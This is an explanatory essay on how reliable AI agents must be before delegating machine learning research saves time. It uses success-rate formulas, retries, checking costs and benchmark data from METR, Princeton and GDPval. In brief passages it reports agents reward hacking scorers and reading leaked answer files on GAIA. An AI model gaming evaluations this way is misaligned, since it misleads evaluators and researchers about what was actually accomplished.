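# How reliable AI agents must be before delegating machine learning research saves time

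## What a success rate says about handing over a research task

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a terminal, without a person choosing each step. Machine learning researchers, who build and study such models, can hand agents parts of their own work. They may ask an agent to reproduce the main result of a published paper or to debug a training run, for instance by finding out why a model that was learning normally suddenly stopped. They may also ask for an ablation, which means removing one component of a method and training again to see how much it contributed.

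Whether delegating a task saves the researcher time depends on how often the agent succeeds, but a common claim is that the time saved is not proportional to the success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time may save very little, because someone has to check every result and redo the failed half by hand. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten leaves little to redo, so it may save a lot. If the claim is right, an improvement from 50 to 90 percent saves the researcher far more additional time than one from 10 to 50. Whether it is right depends on how long checking and redoing take, and on what the success rate is a percentage of.

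An attempt is one run of an agent on one task, from instructions to submitted result. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking attempts, and the success rate is the share of attempts on those tasks that meet the task's standard. Often a script does the marking. For a reproduction task, it can compare the agent's number with the published one. For a debugging task, it can rerun the repaired code and check whether the model now learns. An ablation is harder to mark this way because the agent's conclusion is harder to check with a script than its figures are.

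METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tests them on over a hundred tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained, with success criteria that a program can evaluate. METR runs an agent six times on each task, and reviewers then look for reward hacks, which are attempts that satisfy the scoring program without doing the task as intended. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and it found in follow-up research that agents do substantially worse when scoring is holistic rather than algorithmic. A success rate on these tasks therefore probably overstates how well an agent would do at research, where much of the standard for good work isn't written into a scoring program.

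METR also times skilled people on most of the same tasks, so it can express an agent's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times start each task without prior context, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who knows the project might need much less time.

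### Three ways to score 50 percent

An agent that succeeds in half of its attempts on a set of research tasks might succeed every time on half of the tasks and never on the others. A researcher who learns which tasks the agent can do could then delegate only those and expect every attempt to succeed. But the agent would have the same average if it had a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt at every task. Choosing tasks would then not help, and one success on a task would not make the next attempt at it more likely to succeed, though retrying a failed task would work half the time. The set could also include some tasks the agent always solves, some it never solves, and some it solves only sometimes.

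GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. At least for GPT-5, then, a success rate near 50 percent came largely from a mixture of tasks it did reliably and tasks it always failed. Newer agents have much longer horizons, so their 50 percent success rate applies to longer tasks, where the split may be different.

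An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent on a task will pass all six attempts a little more than half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). GPT-5 may well fail now and then on some of the tasks in the "always" third.

Two measures distinguish cases that have the same average success rate. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt is a coin flip, pass@3 is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent, and pass^3 is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both measures are 50 percent for any k. The last row of the table uses METR's thirds and simplifies by treating the uncertain third as coin flips.

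| How the agent reaches 50 percent | One attempt | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks, never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Thirds: always, never, coin flip | 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

Pass@k is the higher number, but it is useful only if someone can tell which of the k attempts succeeded. Pass^k is closer to what someone needs to know before handing over the same kind of task every week without worrying about it. A benchmark has to run each task more than once to measure either.

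### Reliability as something separate from the average

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish reliability from average performance, a distinction they take from aviation, nuclear power and car safety. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency is the extent to which repeated attempts at the same task end the same way. The Princeton University group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026.

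The study used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. Its 165 GAIA questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and has to leave the booking database in the right state. Neither benchmark includes machine learning research, so the results apply to it only by analogy. GAIA is probably the closer of the two because its tasks are open-ended.

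Both benchmarks also needed fixes before their scores meant much. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the group's ongoing results, agents on GAIA had access to a file containing the answers, and in many cases they went straight to a website that hosted them. The group fixed these problems for the final version.

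To measure consistency, the protocol calls for five runs of each task under identical conditions. If p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed, its outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)². This equals 1 when all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 when they split evenly. The overall score is the average over tasks. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported a range of 30 to 75 percent from the preprint. That range is too low because an earlier formula gave a zero to every task with mixed results. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87.

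GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, succeeds on 62.8 percent of GAIA attempts in Princeton's *Agent* profile of the model, and its outcome consistency in Princeton's *Benchmark* table for GAIA is 0.60. That consistency score implies that two attempts at the same question end differently in roughly a quarter of cases. That share would be 47 percent if GPT-5.5 had the same 62.8 percent chance on every question, and zero if it either always or never solved any given question. Its result falls between these two extremes, as GPT-5's did on METR's tasks.

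Consistency alone doesn't make an agent useful. Another agent in the same table has an accuracy of 25.7 percent and an outcome consistency of 0.82, mostly because it repeatedly fails the same questions. Rabanser and colleagues value consistency at a given accuracy because an agent that succeeds on a fixed 60 percent of tasks is easier to manage than one that succeeds 60 percent of the time on every task. The first agent's owner can learn which tasks it fails. Their consistency dimension also covers the steps an agent takes and the resources it uses. Agents tend to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they use varies considerably, especially on GAIA.

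Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions get worse. The tests made tool calls fail at random, changed the format of data and rephrased the instructions without altering their meaning. Most agents handled failing tools well. Rephrasing lowered accuracy more, and several models lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. This matters to a researcher, who will not word a request the same way twice.

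Predictability concerns whether an agent can tell when it has failed. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration is good if, for example, the agent succeeds on about 80 percent of the attempts it rates at 80. Discrimination is good if successes get higher ratings than failures. An agent that rates every attempt at 70 and succeeds 70 percent of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated and in some recent models got worse.

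Safety here covers only how often an agent breaks rules set for the task, for example by charging a customer the wrong amount, and how serious the breaches are. Newer models break fewer rules. A language model judges safety, which Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The table gives the spread across the 15 agents in Princeton's tracker, averaged over both benchmarks.

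| Measure | What it captures | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of attempts that succeed | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | Same outcome, steps and cost on repeated attempts | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | Match between stated confidence and results | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept under faults, new formats and rephrasing | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Safety | Absence of rule violations, weighted by severity | 0.77 | 1.00 |

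### Why accuracy can rise while reliability does not

Accuracy has risen steeply over two years of releases, while the overall reliability score has risen only a little, and hardly at all on GAIA. This is partly because models tend to be inconsistent at tasks they have only just become able to solve. When a model goes from never solving a task to solving it in three runs out of five, its accuracy rises but its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of approaching a task. Smaller models often match or beat them on consistency.

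The rest is due to the metrics, which the group designed so that accuracy gains would not automatically raise them. Robustness is a ratio, so an agent that loses a fifth of its successes to rephrasing scores 0.8 whether its initial accuracy was 40 or 80 percent. Discrimination depends on how an agent ranks its own attempts, not on how many fail. The most accurate agent in the tracker, at 80.0 percent, scores 0.54 on discrimination, where 0.5 is chance.

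This makes it easy to read too much into a flat reliability score. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3 percent and an outcome consistency of 0.795 for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5 percent and 0.829 for GPT-5.5, released four months later. Accuracy rose by 19 points, while consistency barely changed. But the same numbers imply that the chance of two successes in a row on a task (pass^2) rose from a little over half to about three quarters. That is a large improvement in dependability for someone handing over work, but the consistency score reflects little of it because consistent failure raises the score as much as consistent success.

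Accuracy also limits how inconsistent an agent can be. Because of the square in the formula, average outcome consistency can never be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is the average accuracy. At 50 percent accuracy this floor is zero, so consistency can take any value. At 90 percent it is 0.64, and at 99 percent it is 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but they think this has no practical relevance while models are so far from perfect. That seems too strong for outcome consistency, since the floor is already substantial at 90 percent accuracy.

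It does not improve discrimination, however. An agent that fails one time in ten can be just as confident in the failed result as in the other nine, in which case its user has to check all ten. Rabanser and colleagues therefore think that an agent with 90 percent success and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant whose work someone reviews but unacceptable as a system that runs on its own.

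## Time saved by one attempt: success rate, checking and redoing

The simplest calculation of the time saved covers one attempt at one task. The researcher writes instructions, lets an agent work and checks the result. If the result is good, the researcher uses it; otherwise, the researcher throws it away and does the task by hand.

Let the time the task takes by hand be 1. Whatever happens, the researcher spends some time on writing the instructions and reviewing the attempt. This is the checking cost, c, expressed as a fraction of the time by hand. If the success rate is p, the attempt fails in a share 1 − p of cases, and each failure costs a further 1 for the redo. The expected human time is therefore c + (1 − p). The speedup is the time without the agent divided by the expected time with it:

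speedup = 1 / (c + 1 − p)

Suppose an ablation would take a researcher ten hours by hand. If the researcher delegates it, spends two hours on instructions and review, and the agent succeeds 70 percent of the time, the expected time is 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 hours, a speedup of 2. The five hours is an average, since the researcher spends two hours when the attempt succeeds and twelve when it fails and the researcher has to redo the work by hand.

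The formula leaves out the agent's running time because the researcher can do other work while the agent runs. If the researcher has to wait, c should also include the waiting time.

Delegating takes as long as working by hand when c + 1 − p = 1, so the break-even success rate is p = c. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the task, the agent has to succeed more than a quarter of the time to save time. An agent that succeeds half the time saves time if checking takes less than half as long as the task.

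*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a more general model with the same steps, in which a worker chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check. The worker generally does best by delegating everything or nothing, because the net benefit is proportional to the amount delegated. A small difference in how well two people can check may therefore lead one to delegate all tasks of a certain kind and the other to delegate none.

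The formula also sets two upper limits on the speedup. If writing instructions and checking results took no time, the speedup would be 1/(1 − p), which is 2 at a success rate of 50 percent and 10 at 90 percent. If the agent never failed, the speedup would be 1/c, because the researcher would still have to write instructions and check each result. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares this second limit to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design which states that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

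The values in the table below are calculated from the formula, not measured. A checking time of 0.27 is close to what OpenAI measured for professional work, as described below. The value 0.05 is an assumption for work that a script can mostly check.

| Success rate | Speedup, free checking | Speedup, c = 0.05 | Speedup, c = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
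| 80% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 100.0 | 16.7 | 3.6 |
| 100% | no limit | 20.0 | 3.7 |

### Hours saved and work done per hour

When checking takes little time, the speedup rises slowly at first and then steeply. Each extra percentage point of success removes one hundredth of the original work, which is a larger share of the remaining work when little is left. At c = 0.05 and a 50 percent success rate, the researcher still spends 0.55 of the original time, so removing 0.01 cuts it by about 2 percent. At a 90 percent success rate only 0.15 is left, and removing 0.01 cuts it by about 7 percent. The slope of the curve is the square of the speedup, so one more point of success adds about 0.03 to the speedup at 50 percent and about 0.44 at 90 percent.

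At c = 0.27, one more percentage point of success adds about 0.02 to the speedup at a 50 percent success rate and 0.07 at 90 percent. The curve still bends upwards, but only slightly, because the researcher spends at least 0.27 of the original time however good the agent is. Above a success rate of 73 percent, checking takes more of the researcher's time than redoing, so a quicker way of checking helps more than a more reliable agent. Halving the failure rate from 10 to 5 percent raises the speedup from 6.7 to 10 if c is 0.05, but only from 2.7 to 3.1 if c is 0.27.

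On a given task, a late improvement in the success rate saves as much time as an early one of the same size. The time saved, as a fraction of the time the task takes by hand, is 1 − (c + 1 − p), or p − c, which rises linearly with p. Going from 10 to 50 percent success saves 40 percent of the time by hand, and going from 50 to 90 percent saves another 40 percent. The claim that the later improvement saves far more time is therefore wrong for a fixed list of tasks, at least in this simple model, but it is right about how much a researcher can get done in a fixed number of hours.

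For example, a researcher with a 40-hour week and tasks of four hours each can do ten tasks a week by hand. With c = 0.05, an agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time raises this to 10.5 tasks, one that succeeds half the time to 18, and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time to 67. If the researcher has only ten tasks to do, the same three agents save 2, 18 and 34 hours, so each increase in success rate saves another 16 hours. Research groups often want to run more experiments than they have time for, and for them the speedup is probably the better measure. But they might run out of good ideas or computing power long before they reach 67 experiments a week.

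The time saved departs from the straight line when an agent would take more time than it saves, because nobody has to use it. With c = 0.27, a researcher would sensibly ignore an agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time, so it saves nothing. Raising its success rate to 50 percent saves 23 percent of the time the work takes by hand, and raising it further to 90 percent saves another 40 percent. When checking takes this long, the later improvement therefore saves more hours than the earlier one, even though slow checking flattens the speedup curve.

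### OpenAI's estimate for professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) applied almost the same formula to professional work. It collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience and based on their own work. The required outputs include spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts from the same occupation compared each model's output with a professional's, without labels showing which was which. GDPval doesn't test machine learning research, but it provides estimates of both checking time and success rate.

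In the workflow the group modelled, an expert asks an AI model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The tasks take 404 minutes on average by hand, according to the professionals' estimates, which other reviewers checked. Review takes 109 minutes, or 27 percent of that time. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and the experts preferred its work to the professional's 39 percent of the time. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the speedup is 1.12. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the estimated speedup rises to 1.39.

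The break-even success rate in this workflow is about 28 percent. GPT-4o, an older model, won only 12.5 percent of comparisons and has an estimated speedup of 0.87, so an expert who used it would lose time. o4-mini won 29.1 percent and has an estimated speedup of 1.02. Lijo points out that OpenAI counted only the time the model takes when it described leading models as roughly 100 times faster than experts in its announcement of GDPval.

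The checking cost of 0.27 is uncertain, for several reasons:

- The 109 minutes is the time that graders took to compare and rank pieces of work. Someone who has to put their name to a draft might check it for longer, or might need less time because there is only one draft to read.
- The estimate leaves out the time it takes to write instructions. GDPval's task writers had already supplied the full context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, in particular because it struggled to work out the missing context. In practice, someone has to either write that context or accept a lower success rate.
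- The paper has two averages for the length of the same 220 tasks. Its time calculation uses 404 minutes, but a table of task characteristics lists 9.49 hours. With the longer time, review would take only 19 percent as long as the task, and GPT-5's speedup would be about 1.24.
- The calculation charges for reviewing the model's work but not for reviewing a professional's, although many workplaces do both. If work done by hand also needed 109 minutes of review, GPT-5's speedup would be about 1.20 (again, this is arithmetic on GDPval's averages).

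Newer models do better. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 met or exceeded expert performance on 70.9 percent of GDPval tasks. With c still at 0.27, the formula gives a speedup of about 1.8. This figure is a calculation from the formula, not an OpenAI estimate, and it assumes that reviewing the newer model's work takes just as long.

Results for the models that followed are harder to put into the formula. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, have no GDPval score. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than its predecessor, but we can't work out a success rate without the predecessor's score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports results on its own version of GDPval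 in Elo points, a rating system from chess that compares models with one another, so a model can rank first even if most of its drafts are unusable.

On harder work, success rates can still be below break-even. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark whose subjects include chip design, biology and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems doing the research that improves AI systems. At its release in November 2026, the best model scored 12 percent across all subjects. If checking here too took 0.27 of the time needed to do the task by hand, delegating would give a speedup of 0.87, so working by hand would be faster. If checking took 0.05 of that time, the speedup would be about 1.08. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead.

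### When a failed draft is partly usable

The formula makes four main assumptions: the researcher gives the agent only one attempt, redoes a failed task from scratch, notices every failure, and spends the same time on checking regardless of the success rate. The assumption of a full redo is probably the least realistic. An agent that fails to reproduce a paper's result may still have installed the software, prepared the data and written most of the code. If only the learning rate is wrong, which sets how much each training step changes the model, the researcher can correct it and run the training again.

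Lijo reanalysed GDPval's figures without assuming that experts redo every rejected draft from scratch. If they do, GPT-5's speedup is 1.12, as OpenAI estimated. If rejected drafts take no time to fix, the expert spends only 4.5 minutes waiting and 109 minutes reviewing, and the speedup is 404/113.5, or 3.56. OpenAI's estimate for one attempt is the bottom of this range. The top doesn't depend on the model's quality, because it is the upper limit from checking with a few minutes of waiting added.

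For cases in between, let r be the time it takes to repair or redo a failed result, as a fraction of the time the task takes by hand. The speedup is then 1/(c + (1 − p)r), which is the original formula when r = 1. The next table uses this formula to compare a full redo with a repair that takes half as long.

| Success rate | c = 0.05, full redo | c = 0.05, half redo | c = 0.27, full redo | c = 0.27, half redo |
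|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 6.7 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 16.7 | 18.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Partly usable drafts help unreliable agents most, because those agents fail most often. With c = 0.05 and r = 0.5, even an agent that succeeds one time in ten doubles the researcher's speed. This counts against the claim that an agent with a 50 percent success rate saves very little. If r is less than 1 − c, delegating saves time at any success rate, because even a failed draft saves more time than it takes to check. With c = 0.05, raising the success rate from 50 to 90 percent triples the speedup when r = 0.5, compared with a 3.7-fold increase when failed work must be redone in full.

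GDPval has some evidence on how bad the failures are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to a professional's work. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning the draft was usable but the professional's was better. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23 percent, the new expert thought the model's draft was better than the professional's.

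If an expert redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts and used the rest as they were, GPT-5's speedup would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12. This rough figure isn't quite comparable with 1.12, because the expert would be accepting work that is often worse than a professional's, but it shows how much the speedup depends on the standard for accepting a draft. GDPval's success rate measures how often a model beats an experienced professional, and many users don't need work that good.

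A mistake may ruin more of the work in research than in office work. A slide deck with one weak section is still mostly usable. But if an agent has accidentally trained a model on the test data, all the results are worthless, and the researcher has to repeat every run even if the mistake takes one line to fix. This might still take little of the researcher's own time, since the computer does the repeating. If an ablation removed the wrong component, only the code for running it may be reusable.

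A failed draft can also add more time than redoing the task takes. Researchers may spend hours looking for the fault in an agent's code before they start again, which makes r greater than 1. At r = 1.2 and c = 0.27, the break-even success rate rises from 27 to 39 percent. On GDPval's figures, GPT-5's speedup would fall to 0.99. The bottom of Lijo's range is not a true minimum, because it assumes that people never spend time trying to fix drafts they later abandon.

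Huang and colleagues also extended their model to cases where the worker redoes only part of a task after finding an error. Their main results still held, including the sharp switches between delegating everything and delegating nothing.

### Does checking get cheaper as agents improve?

The basic formula uses the same c for an agent that fails half the time and one that fails once in a hundred attempts, but a sensible reviewer would probably check the more reliable agent less. Lijo models checking as a search for an error that may not exist. The longer the reviewer searches without finding one, the less likely further searching is to find one. The reviewer should stop when the errors that another minute of checking is likely to prevent no longer justify spending that minute.

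In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, and a missed error wastes ten hours later. His formula gives a best checking time of about 20 minutes if half of all drafts contain an error, 12 minutes if one in ten does, and less than a minute if one in a hundred does. Below an error rate of about 0.85 percent, checking isn't worth the time. The best checking time falls by the same number of minutes each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten. A fixed c would therefore understate the speedup of a very reliable agent relative to a mediocre one, and the real speedup would rise more steeply at high success rates than the tables show.

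This result is theoretical and depends on an assumption about how quickly reviewers find errors. When Lijo tried other assumptions, the simple relationship with the error rate no longer held. The result also requires reviewers to know how often the agent fails.

Lijo tested part of the model with an Anthropic AI reviewer that checked short financial summaries against company filings. The reviewer could look up as many as nine lines, enough to check every figure. Its instructions gave the error rate of the summaries, the cost of a lookup and the cost of a missed error. In 96 percent of 120 reviews, it looked up either nothing or all nine lines. When the error rate was 10 percent or more, it always checked everything. At 5 percent it did so about half the time, and at 2 percent it usually checked nothing.

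If human researchers behaved the same way, c would stay constant over most of the range and then drop suddenly to little more than the time it takes to write instructions. The fixed c would then be a good approximation between 50 and 90 percent and a poor one above that. The experiment doesn't show that people would behave this way, because it tested a single model that was following cost figures in its instructions, and a person with a deadline has other reasons to skip a check.

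### Failures on the longest tasks

The formula can also go wrong when tasks differ in length, because an average success rate counts short and long tasks equally, while redoing a long one takes far more time. In GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

Suppose a researcher delegates a one-hour task and a nine-hour task, and the agent reliably succeeds at the short one and fails at the long one. Its success rate is 50 percent, so with c = 0.27 the formula predicts a speedup of 1.3. But the researcher spends 2.7 hours on checking and nine on redoing the long task, for a total of 11.7 hours, which is longer than the ten hours the work would take without the agent. Patwardhan and colleagues also multiply the average failure rate by the average task time, so their estimate of 1.12 is probably somewhat too high.

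The formula gives the right answer if p is the share of working hours in the successful tasks, here 10 percent. A researcher who knows where the agent tends to fail can do better by delegating only the one-hour task. Checking it takes about 16 minutes, so the two tasks together take about nine and a quarter hours.

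## When trying again makes up for low reliability

A researcher whose agent fails doesn't have to redo the task by hand straight away, because the agent can try again. The checking cost c then applies to each attempt. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever happened before, one success takes 1/p attempts on average. The expected human time is c/p of the time the task takes by hand, so:

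speedup = p / c

At c = 0.05, retrying raises the speedup from 1.8 with a single attempt to 10 for an agent that succeeds half the time, and from 6.7 to 18 for one that succeeds 90 percent of the time. The break-even success rate is still p = c.

The option to retry failed tasks is a serious objection to the claim that most of the gain comes from high reliability. With ten four-hour tasks, a researcher spends 20 hours if the agent succeeds 10 percent of the time, 4 hours at 50 percent, and 2.2 hours at 90 percent. Raising the success rate from 10 to 50 percent therefore saves 16 hours, while raising it from 50 to 90 percent saves less than two. The speedup is proportional to the success rate, so the 90 percent agent gives only 1.8 times the speedup of the 50 percent agent, however long checking takes.

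The formula holds only if the researcher recognises every failure and the attempts are independent, meaning that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one at the same task more likely to fail. OpenAI's estimate that repeated drafts raise GPT-5's speedup on GDPval to 1.39 matches the formula when every draft has an independent 39 percent chance of success.

### When the same tasks keep failing

GPT-5 always solved some of METR's tasks and never solved others, which suggests that attempts are far from independent. To show how this affects retries, the example below uses the earlier simplification, in which an agent always solves a third of tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest. The numbers are calculated, not measured, and assume c = 0.05 and a researcher who allows k attempts and then does the task by hand.

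- A task the agent always solves takes one attempt, so it costs 0.05.
- A task it never solves costs 0.05 for each of the k attempts and then 1 for the work by hand, or 1 + 0.05k.
- A coin-flip task needs 2(1 − 0.5ᵏ) attempts on average, at 0.05 each, and the researcher still has to do it by hand with probability 0.5ᵏ.

| Attempts allowed | Always solved | Never solved | Coin flip | Average human time | Speedup |
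|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.325 | 0.492 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.213 | 0.471 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.156 | 0.469 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.128 | 0.476 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.101 | 0.550 | 1.82 |

The best number of attempts is four, though three is almost as good. With four, the speedup is about 2.1 instead of 10. Allowing ten attempts is no better than allowing one.

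Retrying eventually stops saving time because each failure is evidence that the agent can't do the task. The first attempt has a 50 percent chance of success. If all earlier attempts have failed, the chance falls to 17 percent for the second attempt, 10 percent for the third, 5.6 percent for the fourth and 2.9 percent for the fifth. Each retry takes 5 percent of the time the task would take by hand and saves all of that time if it succeeds, so it is worth making only if its chance of success is above 5 percent. This makes the fourth attempt, which is barely above that threshold, the last one worth making.

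Suppose an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time fails in the same pattern, so that it always solves 13 of every 15 tasks, has a 50 percent chance of solving another, and always fails the last. Four attempts are again best, raising its speedup from 6.7 to 7.5.

| Success rate | One attempt | Unlimited independent retries | Up to four attempts, failures mostly repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 10 | 2.1 |
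| 90% | 6.7 | 18 | 7.5 |

Retries reduce the 90 percent agent's advantage from a factor of 3.7 to 1.8 if failures are independent, but only to 3.5 if failures mostly repeat. Whether retries make up for low reliability therefore depends almost entirely on how often an agent that has failed a task fails it again.

### How often repeated runs agree

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 26 AI models and 228 tasks. It groups the runs by model and task and counts how many groups were unanimous, meaning that every run succeeded or every run failed. Some agreement is expected, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. A statistical model that assumes runs are independent, and that the chance of success depends only on the AI and on how long the task takes a person, predicts that about 60 percent of groups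 would be unanimous. In the data, 83 percent were, so mixed results were less than half as common as predicted.

The prediction assumes that attempts are independent and that all tasks of the same length are equally hard for a given AI. Part of the extra agreement between attempts must therefore come from tasks that are harder or easier than their length suggests. This makes little difference when deciding whether to retry, because a researcher who knows roughly how long a task would take, but not whether the agent can do it, can still take a failure as a sign that the next attempt will fail too.

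Nguyen and Fithian also found that one difficulty score per task and one ability score per AI don't fully account for the agreement. Some AIs do unexpectedly well or badly on particular tasks. A researcher may therefore do better to give the next attempt to a different AI than to rerun the same one, although a task that is hard for one AI is usually hard for others too.

Another measure is how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed several times in a row. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a preprint by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría that fitted curves to METR's data for four runs all succeeding. The 50 percent horizon for four successes was on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary one in METR's older data release and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one. Merlet Echavarría rightly treats this as a reliability gap, but it would be much wider if failures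 were independent. An agent would then need an 84 percent chance of success on each run to succeed four times in a row half the time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). Based on the slopes that Zhao fitted to the newer release, 19 of the 20 models would need tasks at least five times shorter to reach that rate. If an agent solved each task either every time or never, there would be no gap.

Runs might also agree because METR launched them together, for example if a server fault ruined a whole afternoon's attempts. In that case, waiting a day and trying again would help. Zhao compared runs from the same batch with runs from different batches and found no sign that runs launched together agree more. But the test was weak, detecting the effect at most 13 percent of the time in simulations where launching runs together made them slightly more alike.

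Results from other benchmarks are more favorable to retries. For every model it tested, Princeton reports a substantial gap between succeeding at least once in several attempts and succeeding every time. GPT-5.5's scores on GAIA imply that a second attempt after a failure succeeds about a third of the time (again, calculated from the published averages). If attempts were independent, it would succeed 63 percent of the time, and in the example with thirds, 17 percent. A retry with a one-in-three chance of success is well worth making if checking takes 0.05 of the time needed to do the task by hand, but only just worth making at GDPval's 0.27.

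### Moving on to another task

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects to measuring agents at a 50 percent success rate. Marcus (2026), in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls it "a low bar" that doesn't measure reliable performance. A reader commenting on the post argues that in research, "50% success is genuinely transformative" when a person checks the output before anything ships, because the person can keep the wins and discard the rest.

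The reader is right that the calculation with thirds leaves out someone who discards a failed task and delegates a different one. For that person, it doesn't matter whether the agent would have failed the first task again. Suppose a researcher has a hundred ideas for experiments, each of which would take four hours by hand. At c = 0.05, delegating each of them once takes 20 hours of instructions and checking. If half succeed, the researcher has 50 results that would have taken 200 hours by hand. The speedup is 10, as in the retry formula, even if the agent would fail the other 50 experiments on every attempt.

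Keeping only the agent's successes works only if the researcher doesn't need any particular result. An early search for promising ideas may come close to meeting this condition. It isn't met when a paper needs a specific ablation to support its main claim, or when a training run must be debugged before other work can continue. The agent may also succeed mostly on shorter tasks. Over time, a group that keeps only the successes will be left with the experiments its agent can't do, which may include the important ones.

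The reader also limits the claim, saying that 50 percent reliability would be a disaster in a product whose output goes straight to customers, which would need somewhere between 95 and 99.9 percent.

### Tasks that a program can score

When a program can score the result, retries take almost none of the researcher's time. But retries alone don't help much with tasks the agent never solves. In the example with thirds, if writing instructions takes 0.05 times as long as doing the task by hand, and scoring and retries take none of the researcher's time, the researcher still has to do a third of the tasks by hand, so the speedup is 1/(0.05 + 0.33), or about 2.6. Automatic scoring helps far more if the agent can see what went wrong and build on its previous attempt, because its chance of success can then improve with each attempt.

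Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, describes how this works in software engineering. The agent writes a set of tests, then spends a very long time improving its program against them. It sometimes gets confused or makes bad decisions, but the tests expose most of the damage and the agent can repair it. Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. With an hour or two of his guidance and occasional reminders, the agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was of low quality.

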